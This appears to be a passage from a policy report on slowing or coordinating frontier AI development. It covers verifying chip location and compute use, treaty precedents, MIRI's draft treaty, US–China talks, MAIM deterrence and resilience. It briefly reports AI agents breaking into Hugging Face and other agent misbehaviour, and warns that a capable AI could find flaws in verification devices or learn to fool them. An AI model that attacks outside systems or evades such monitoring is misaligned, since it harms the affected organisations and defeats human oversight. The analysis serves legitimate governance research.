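Between visits, timing a chip's replies could help to verify its location. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres. This would reveal if a chip had been moved to another continent, unless someone had extracted its key, but it wouldn't show what the chip was computing.

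Checking that is the most difficult part. One approach combines recording with random tests:

1. A device on the data centre's network cables records fingerprints of the traffic between the chips. These are short codes that don't reveal the data.
2. The developer declares what work the chips did, and keeps the data and intermediate results.
3. Inspectors pick some stretches of that work at random, and a small group of computers that both states trust runs them again.
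4. The trusted computers compare the results with the fingerprints and report only whether they match.

If a fraction f of the work doesn't match its declaration and the inspectors test k stretches, the chance of finding at least one mismatch is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

Testing 300 stretches of a developer's work gives a 95% chance of catching it if it lied about 1% of that work, so inspectors wouldn't have to repeat a whole training run. But the recorder has to see all the traffic, and both sides have to trust the computers that do the retesting. The same calculation can come out slightly differently on different chips, so the comparison has to allow for small differences without giving developers room to cheat.

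*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, through measures such as whistleblower programs and staff interviews. If the layers were fully independent and each had only a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64. In practice, some layers would fail together. A state that kept a data centre off the register would escape the chip features and both kinds of device, leaving only the layers that rely on people.

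The methods differ a lot in how soon states could use them:

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, power and trade data | That a large data centre exists | In use now |
| Inspections | How many chips a site has, and how they are connected | Possible now if the host state agrees |
| Informants and interviews | What the staff are working on | Possible now, but less reliable in a closed society |
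| Location checks | Roughly where a registered chip is | Possible soon, since they need little new hardware |
| Network recorders and retesting | Whether declared work is the work the chips did | Need more development and testing against attack |
| Secure features in chips | What a chip is running | Need new chips, so they would take years to spread |

Baker and colleagues emphasize that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. In its report, MIRI is more hopeful about what is possible without them, because physical access can often replace a technical device. An inspector who can walk around a data centre, examine its wiring and question its engineers doesn't depend on a chip working perfectly. States could therefore start checking sooner if they let foreign inspectors in, but few governments would welcome Chinese or American inspectors into their most secret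 laboratories.

Better AI might also undermine the checks on compliance. Recorders and trusted computers can have flaws, and a state could use its best model to find them. The MIRI report warns that it may be very difficult to build mechanisms that can resist a very capable AI. The checks would be easier to secure if states reached an agreement early, while AI is less capable.

A check also has to catch cheating in time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, aims to detect missing bomb-grade material within about a month, because that is roughly how long a state might need to turn it into a weapon. Nobody knows how long a secret AI project would need to gain a dangerous lead. Monthly inspections would be ample if it took a year, but too slow if recursive self-improvement could produce that lead in a few weeks.

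### Missiles and germs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that bitter rivals can let each other's inspectors in. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692, many of them in front of inspectors. Each side kept a team stationed outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* takes "trust, but verify", a Russian proverb Ronald Reagan was fond of, as a model for pacing AI.

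The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile and left the treaty in 2019. But while the inspections lasted, they gave each side good reason to believe the other had disarmed.

Missiles are easier to inspect than AI. They are large and have no civilian use, and because the 1987 INF Treaty banned a whole class of them, finding a single one was proof of cheating. AI chips are small and have many harmless uses, and a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one. A model's weights can also be copied, so a government can never be sure that another has destroyed every copy. The incentive to cheat is different too. Cheating on the treaty would have gained the United States or the Soviet Union little, because both kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, whereas a state that secretly built superintelligence might gain an advantage over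 every other state.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret program, which grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the program existed.

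This shows the danger of relying on promises that nobody can check, or on whistleblowers to expose violations. Thousands of people knew, and it still took more than 15 years for someone with enough knowledge to get out. An attempt to add inspections to the convention failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials thought inspections would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and military laboratories, and AI companies would raise the same two objections to being inspected.

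But a germ weapons laboratory can be small and look like a vaccine factory. Frontier AI currently requires huge numbers of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city, so a project on the scale of OpenAI's or Anthropic's would be much harder to hide than Sverdlovsk was. Research on algorithms is easier to hide because it leaves almost nothing to see. Training will also become easier to hide if it needs fewer chips each year.

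Some of the IAEA's experience falls between these two cases. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the agency's tools, mechanism by mechanism, with what AI verification would require. The agency checks that states don't divert nuclear technology to military use. In the 1980s it regularly inspected Iraq's declared sites while Iraq worked on a bomb at undeclared ones. After the Gulf War exposed this, the agency obtained wider powers to look for undeclared work in countries that agreed to them. Inspecting only registered data centres under an AI agreement would repeat this mistake. Nuclear inspectors can also find traces of uranium by swabbing a wall years after the work was done, but a deleted training run leaves no such residue.

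### Proposals to limit or ban

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last at least until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Such different people could all sign partly because the statement is only one sentence long and leaves out details they might have argued about, such as exactly what to prohibit and who would enforce it.

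MIRI filled in many of these details the following month. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), imagines a coalition led by the United States and China, with these thresholds:

| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
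| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed, with monitoring |
| Owning a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in registered and monitored facilities |

The upper limit is about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, so it would stop anyone from training models like today's frontier models. People could keep using existing models. The separate limit on further training matters because companies now get some of their largest gains from such training.

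A group of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which explains the very low threshold for chips. The threshold still leaves a gap, since about 60 such groups training together over the internet could reach that total in roughly a month if distance didn't slow them down. The draft would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. MIRI believed its rules would have been sufficient at the time, but that new training methods could weaken them. It also acknowledged that governments lacked the political will.

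*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier treaty proposals, suggests a less drastic treaty that would let developers exceed a threshold of computing power, but only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the developers' models, security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it considered the risk unacceptable. Such a treaty would restrict developers less when things were going well. However, it would require judging whether a new model is safe, which is harder than measuring computing power.

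US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that the list of traits was broad enough to criminalise AI that people already use. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress.

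A narrower ban would affect fewer existing products but be harder to enforce, because AI already does part of the research at every leading company and officials would have to decide how much to allow. Unless China adopted a similar law, either version would amount to a unilateral pause. That pause might still make an agreement more likely, because the country could point to limits it had already placed on its own companies instead of only promising them.

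### Who would watch the watchers?

Enforcing a halt could require governments to know who owns every powerful group of chips, what those chips are doing and what AI researchers are working on. Critics fear that a body with that much knowledge and the authority to stop people's work would itself be dangerous. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, rejects any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

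How intrusive an agreement would be depends on what it limits. A register of large data centres would affect perhaps a few hundred organisations and would barely affect ordinary people's privacy. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s would cover far more organisations, including many universities and small companies, because that many chips cost roughly half a million dollars new. It would still not cover home computers. If better algorithms later let people train dangerous models on ordinary hardware, the surveillance would have to extend to that hardware or the agreement would fail.

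Supporters reply that a good check reveals very little. In the retesting scheme, inspectors would learn only whether the developer's declaration was accurate, not what was in the training data or what customers had asked. That is a good answer for chips and training runs, if the devices can be made to work, but there is no comparable device for research. To enforce a ban on certain ideas, governments would have to read papers before publication, question scientists or monitor their messages, and they could easily abuse any of these powers.

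Monitoring chips raises a fear about power that is partly separate from the fear about privacy. Chips that report their location could also contain a hidden off switch, which would give whoever controlled it power over every country that used them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any, but China's suspicion suggests that it wouldn't accept monitoring hardware that only Americans had designed. Both sides would have to be able to take the devices apart, which might also teach them how to fool the devices.

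An agreement need not create a world government. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other without a central authority. But if two countries limited AI only between themselves, they would worry about AI development elsewhere, and if they then controlled everyone else's chips, other countries might see them as a cartel. Baker and colleagues accept that their verification methods need safeguards against the abuse and concentration of power. These might include shared control of the monitoring equipment, published rules and an expiry date that members can extend only by renewing the agreement.

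The other reply is that a race may concentrate power more than an agreement would. If a single company or government gained a decisive advantage, nobody could check its power. Anyone who expects this should accept a fairly powerful inspectorate as the lesser danger, though the inspectorate looks like the greater danger to someone who expects AI to keep spreading among many competitors. The objection is weakest against a register of large data centres and strongest against a lasting ban on research.

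### What the United States and China have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start the current round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). China may recognize this too and share less as a result.

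China's commerce ministry counts a conversation during trade negotiations in September as its country's first dialogue with the US on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments formally established the dialogue, planned its next exchange for November and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

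The American and Chinese governments used different terms for the subject of their dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had adopted the term, but the Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes next to the American one, uses "AI" throughout. More seriously, neither text defines what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

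In Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what China and the US might settle in their November AI dialogue. The two sides could agree on how to grade risks and what counts as a serious loss of control. They could also decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens to a side that doesn't report them. The account also wanted more countries to take part in discussions of AI.

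On 10 November Bessent described a similar but less demanding agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and to set up the direct alert channel. A week later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

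Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue, so Washington may count it as November's exchange. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate session or published results from one. Five days after the leaders met, Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as planned for November.

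An understanding about military AI did come out of Shenzhen. Bessent said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These are different rules, since many military decisions are minor. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding would be useful in a crisis, but a state could honour it fully and still build superintelligence as fast as it liked.

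The American and Chinese governments publicly disagree about how far to cooperate on AI. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address its security risks together and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Kratsios supports dialogue as long as it doesn't "drift toward global governance". Bessent considers America's technological lead the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models. The voluntary White House Accord fits the American approach, since it doesn't limit the speed of AI development.

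China's position sounds more favorable to an agreement, but "human control" is an easy principle to endorse, and Xi has not publicly offered to cap his country's training runs or admit inspectors. The only way to learn whether China would accept a real limit is to propose one that binds both sides and includes inspections, which Washington has not publicly done.

The incident channel could still help if it gave both countries evidence about the danger that neither had reason to dismiss as the other's propaganda. But governments can report only the incidents they know about. After the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI took four days to realise that its own agents were behind it, so an American official would have had nothing to report to Beijing until then. A useful channel would therefore need domestic rules requiring companies to monitor their models and report accidents quickly.

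Abiri thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an alert comes after something has gone wrong. Trump and Xi have another chance to take this up at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their tariff truce runs out on 10 January, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who expects both sides to start with something easier than AI, such as farm trade.

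## Is there a course between racing and stopping?

Neither the companies nor the two governments have agreed to limit how fast AI advances, and they may not for years. In the meantime, a developer that is ahead can use its lead to work on safety, or try to get companies to compete on caution. States can threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. Competitors can pool some of their work, and the rest of society can prepare for powerful AI so that accidents and attacks do less damage.

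### Spending a lead

A company that is far enough ahead can slow down and still finish first. As long as its lead lasts, it can accept every premise of the dilemma and still deny that it must either compete dangerously or fall behind.

Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If it stops improving its models, the rival draws level in three months. If it works at half speed, its lead lasts six months, but half of six is still three. In general, a leader that advances at a fraction r of its rival's speed uses up a lead of L months in

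L/(1 − r) months,

and however it divides up the time, it can give at most L months to caution.

American companies acting together could instead use their lead over China, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months. That is two to four times as much time as the company in the example could use alone, but the companies would need an agreement or a law to act together.

How much safety this would buy depends on how fast research reduces the danger. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%, it would fall to these levels:

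| Time spent on safety | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year | Risk falls by 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 19.5% | 17% | 11% |
| 6 months | 19% | 14% | 6% |
| 12 months | 18% | 10% | 2% |

People who think alignment will take decades might expect progress at the slowest of these rates. If they do, they should expect little from using up even the whole American lead. Amodei is more hopeful because he considers today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

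A developer can't safely use up its whole lead, because its rivals keep their best models to themselves and it doesn't know exactly how long the lead is. It also has to allow for theft, as a spy who copied a model's weights could wipe out a nine-month lead overnight. Published methods and distillation help a rival more slowly, since it still has to train its own model. A rival that relied on them to catch up would then find it much harder to pull ahead, because it would have nobody left to copy.

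In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) warns that American companies are not on course to keep out a hostile state's spies. He thinks a slower pace would give them time to improve their security. It makes sense to use a lead for this first, since a lead that someone can steal may not last long enough to use for anything else. Anthropic gave security as one of its main reasons for delaying its next model.

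Parrack also thinks that America's real advantage over China is having more chips rather than being months ahead. By his estimate, the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, so 3.5 times the computing power makes it only about 1.9 times as fast. The American company could match its counterpart's speed with 1/3.5, or 29%, of its computing power and use the other 71% for safety, security and customers without losing any of its lead.

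The United States' advantage would be even larger in running AI than in developing it. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run AI for every 0.5 China had left, or 17 times as much.

Parrack considers three objections. China might pool its chips in one project while American companies stayed divided, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. The first is a serious problem for his estimate of research speed, because his figure of 3.5 compares single companies. The second becomes more serious the longer a slowdown lasts, since China is building its own chip industry. The advantage in chips also doesn't help an American company that is worried about another American company. Others, such as Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to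 China*, would not risk a slowdown at all.

Parrack even doubts that being careful slows a company down much. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has had to notify more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehavior. A company that worked more steadily might get just as far. This argument is plausible when accidents are serious enough to stop work. But OpenAI stayed at the front despite its accidents, so a rival watching it in September 2026 could have concluded that recklessness was a good strategy.

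### The race to the top

Amodei thinks that when one developer takes more care, its rivals often copy it, whereas the dilemma assumes that they carry on as before. He writes in his November essay that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. He asks each one to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He reports that after a few candidates do this, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect, and any company can use the safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

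The spread of safety frameworks fits his account. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google the next May. The British government had also been pressing companies for their safety policies, so Anthropic's example wasn't the only cause. But by 2026 all three companies had made some of their promises depend on what rivals did, so either they had stopped imitating each other or they were now doing so in weakening their commitments.

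Embedded evaluators are a more recent example. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outsiders lasting access to its work. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside groups, including METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Amodei's example may well have influenced OpenAI. However, OpenAI also had its own accident to answer for, and between the two announcements both companies signed the White House Accord, which calls for outside auditors.

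An AI developer that restricts how its models are used can lose some customers to a competitor and gain others. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused in February to let the US government use its AI for military purposes without restrictions. The government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its models. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, signed a deal with the Department of War on 28 February, and some OpenAI users switched to Anthropic in protest.

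Amodei admits there is "a real tension" in his strategy, since a company that leads has more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. The speed-up may be large. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that the boom in generative AI might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence, and he points out that Amodei's account doesn't require Anthropic to be first. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top also works from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz therefore sees little reason for Anthropic to lead and speed up the field when it could set an example from second place. Whether he is right depends on how much influence a company would lose by dropping back, which nobody has measured. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a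 practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, so other companies may overestimate how much recruits care.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but doesn't want the leading company to set the pace for everyone. He thinks regulation should change what companies are rewarded for. A law would apply even to companies that don't care what recruits think of them.

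The race to the top works best for practices that barely slow a company down, such as letting in outside evaluators. A long delay could make a company lose the lead, and a better reputation among recruits would not make up for that.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Two states might also hold each other back without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it produced a system that could dominate other states. If both sides expect this, neither gains by racing to build superintelligence. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

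The sabotage could start small. A state might first spy on a rival's project, then secretly hack it to spoil a training run, then openly attack its data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons. Missiles would be a last resort. Each state could keep developing AI, but only at a pace the other tolerated.

For this to work, each state must be able to see what its rival's projects are doing and damage the dangerous ones. It must fear the rival's superintelligence more than retaliation. Both must understand roughly which projects would provoke an attack and how far the attacks might go. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make this clear in advance, and to build large data centres far from cities so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

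Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the prediction into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives these odds:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects that an American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | 60% |
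| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying one person's probability estimates together gives a chance of about 25% that sabotage, or the fear of it, slows AI down by six months or more. Those estimates could be wrong. For example, China might prefer to stay close behind and copy American models, in which case it would have no need for sabotage.

There is also no clear line for a state to defend. A nuclear strike is a single event, but AI takes over AI research gradually, and outsiders find that kind of progress hardest to observe. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which of its drones a NATO country would shoot down, but it would probably send more if it knew that none would be. A state that began with small attacks could also show its rival where the line was before anyone fired a missile.

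Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry more about what happens if the small attacks stop working. AI might become so good at finding and fixing security flaws that neither hackers nor saboteurs could get in. A state that still wanted to stop its rival would have only missiles left, and it might fire them at the wrong data centre if it misjudged where the rival was training its best model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect deterrence to be temporary, because bombing data centres doesn't stop algorithms from improving, and developers might eventually not need large data centres. They add that each state would want AI that could prevail over a powerful adversary, which is a worrying goal for anyone who fears power-seeking AI.

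Deterrence also conflicts with spending a lead, because a developer has to lock out foreign spies to keep its lead, but deterrence works only if they can get in. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of security, since a rival that can neither watch a project nor hack it may decide to bomb it. Better security might therefore protect America's lead but also make war more likely.

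Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause, and that neither side could check whether the other was keeping its word. But their plan relies on each state knowing a lot about the other's projects. If China could see American AI development well enough to know when to attack it, it could probably also check compliance with much of an agreement, especially with inspectors. Deterrence adds a penalty for cheating, which a moratorium would also need.

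Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to their critics that states would be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, and that the right measures could make this more stable. This is the best argument for taking MAIM seriously, because a government that races has to reckon with sabotage whether or not it likes the idea. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether states should pursue deterrence, but acknowledge that a race also raises the risk of nuclear war. They say deterrence might give rivals time to learn to cooperate, if it doesn't make them too hostile to try.

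### Sharing the research

Developers could take care with less effort if they shared safety work. One company's method for catching a deceptive model could protect all of them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think rival states could cooperate on safety techniques, defences against misuse and ways to verify agreements, even if they couldn't agree to slow down. During the Cold War, the United States let the Soviet Union know about the coded locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without permission, because it was safer if both sides had them.

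Such benefits could also help to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, because rivals that work together gain more from mutual restraint. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final table of payoffs, a state gets 5 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. If p is the probability that its rival holds back, it should hold back too when

5p > 3p + 1 × (1 − p),

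which means p > 1/3. The two philosophers intend only the order of the numbers to be taken seriously, and the 5 already assumes that cooperation goes well.

Sharing safety research can also speed up the race. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as alignment research, and it helped make ChatGPT good enough to start the boom. Many methods that make a model do what its developer wants also make it more useful. It is better to start by sharing tests for dangerous abilities and reports of accidents, since they do less to help a rival build a stronger model.

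In September 2026, OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Nine days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that a deal for the two companies to probe each other's models had collapsed after reaching the contract stage. OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models in 2025, so Ehsan goes too far in blaming the collapse on a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. But their models are now worth much more, and the companies have more to hide.

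They also get on badly. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) traces much of the race to the split between the two companies. Competition law gives them another reason not to cooperate. The customers who sued four developers that month based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

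### One project instead of many

A more ambitious idea, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European particle physics laboratory, is for rival countries to build the most powerful AI together. Each member would know what the others were doing because its own scientists would work alongside theirs. Members would also share the results, so none would lose by another's success. In the 2013 race model, this means less enmity and fewer teams, and either one usually reduces the risk.

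Rivals have worked together on a joint scientific project before. Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev backed a joint project on nuclear fusion at their first summit in 1985. It became ITER, an experimental reactor in France whose members today include the United States, Russia and China. But the members took until 2006 to sign the agreement, and they don't expect the reactor to begin its main research until the 2030s. That is slow compared with AI, where companies release new models every few months. Each member of a joint AI project would also want to take home what it learned, because it could bring a quick military advantage, which ITER does not.

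A joint project would reduce the danger only if its members stopped competing with it. Otherwise it would be one more competitor. If they did stop, it would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, and whoever controlled its governing board would have the kind of power that people fear the winner of a race would gain. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent such a concentration of power. OpenAI benefits if it has no outside project to compete with, but the worry is reasonable. Splitting control among several countries would help, since each could block the others.

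### What became of OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits the company to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI and start helping it. OpenAI left the details to each case, but wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

If every developer made and kept such a promise, only one would still be competing in the last stage of the race. However, each of the others would have to explain to its investors why it was helping a competitor. The Charter also doesn't specify which project to help if several are equally close, as the leading companies now seem to be.

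The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit its Charter's pledge to step aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could mean a joint pause, but Altman doesn't specify what would trigger one or commit OpenAI to giving up anything. Desmarais concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside. Formally, this is less certain, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August with the pledge in it, and the company does not appear to have withdrawn it. In practice, OpenAI is unlikely to hand its work to Anthropic after committing $750 billion to computing power.

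### Preparing everyone else

All these courses aim to change what AI developers do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think that people who worry about AI pay too much attention to developers. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects on society to arrive more slowly, only as fast as people and organisations can change. They argue that aligning models is only one of many defences, and that the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand AI's risks.

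In medicine, for example, AI might discover drugs much faster, but each drug would still have to go through years of clinical trials. People who expect superintelligence to cure nearly everything quickly tend to forget this, and those who point it out tend not to go further. Kapoor and his co-authors want to know how to make testing faster without making it less safe. Two of them had made a related argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet and objects to treating it as a separate species.

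If they are right, the dilemma is less severe. A careless developer is less likely to cause a catastrophe, because other safeguards limit the harm its model can do. Coming second also matters less, because a country that has the best AI three months early can't reorganise its army, factories and hospitals in that time.

Resilience covers many ordinary precautions. Altman, who made it one of OpenAI's principles, cites using AI to secure important software and developing defences that work against any new pathogen. Governments can take such precautions without China's agreement, and the precautions would still help if somebody broke an agreement or ran a small project that nobody was watching. Kapoor and his co-authors expect very capable models to stay widely available, so they put less faith in keeping AI out of the wrong hands.

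But slow institutions hold back only the uses of AI that need their cooperation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without needing the company to adopt them. An AI that acts on its own, or for a criminal, can do harm at its own speed, while hospitals and power companies may take years to replace their old software. Faster AI development gives them less time to do so. Resilience therefore works better alongside a slowdown than as a substitute for one. Kapoor and his co-authors agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to people who want to preserve the status quo for its own sake.

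### If only a full stop is safe

Yudkowsky and Soares would say that all these courses end with somebody building a superintelligence that nobody can control. An extra year doesn't help much if alignment takes decades. A race to the top leads companies to copy the best available practice, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is nowhere near good enough. A joint project would lose control of its AI just as a private one would. Patching software wouldn't protect people from an AI far better than they are at strategy and invention. On this view, the dilemma's second premise is wrong, since developers can't make AI safe by spending more time or money when nobody yet knows how to do it.

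Kapoor and his co-authors think some of the AI industry's harshest critics have too much in common with its chief executives. Both groups expect superintelligence to overcome every human obstacle, and they disagree mainly about whether to welcome it. The critics therefore concentrate on slowing the growth of AI's capabilities and neglect everything else that could keep people safe.

Part of this disagreement is about facts that researchers can test. Kapoor and his co-authors see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. If AI can't do such research, recursive self-improvement may be further off than many people fear, which would leave more time to prepare.

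The result is only a snapshot, and they plan to repeat the test regularly as models improve. It may also matter less than it seems, because a lot of AI research is easy to check. For example, researchers can measure whether a change to a training method makes a model better at predicting text. AI that was good only at finding such improvements could greatly speed up progress, long before it could write a paper that impressed a reviewer.
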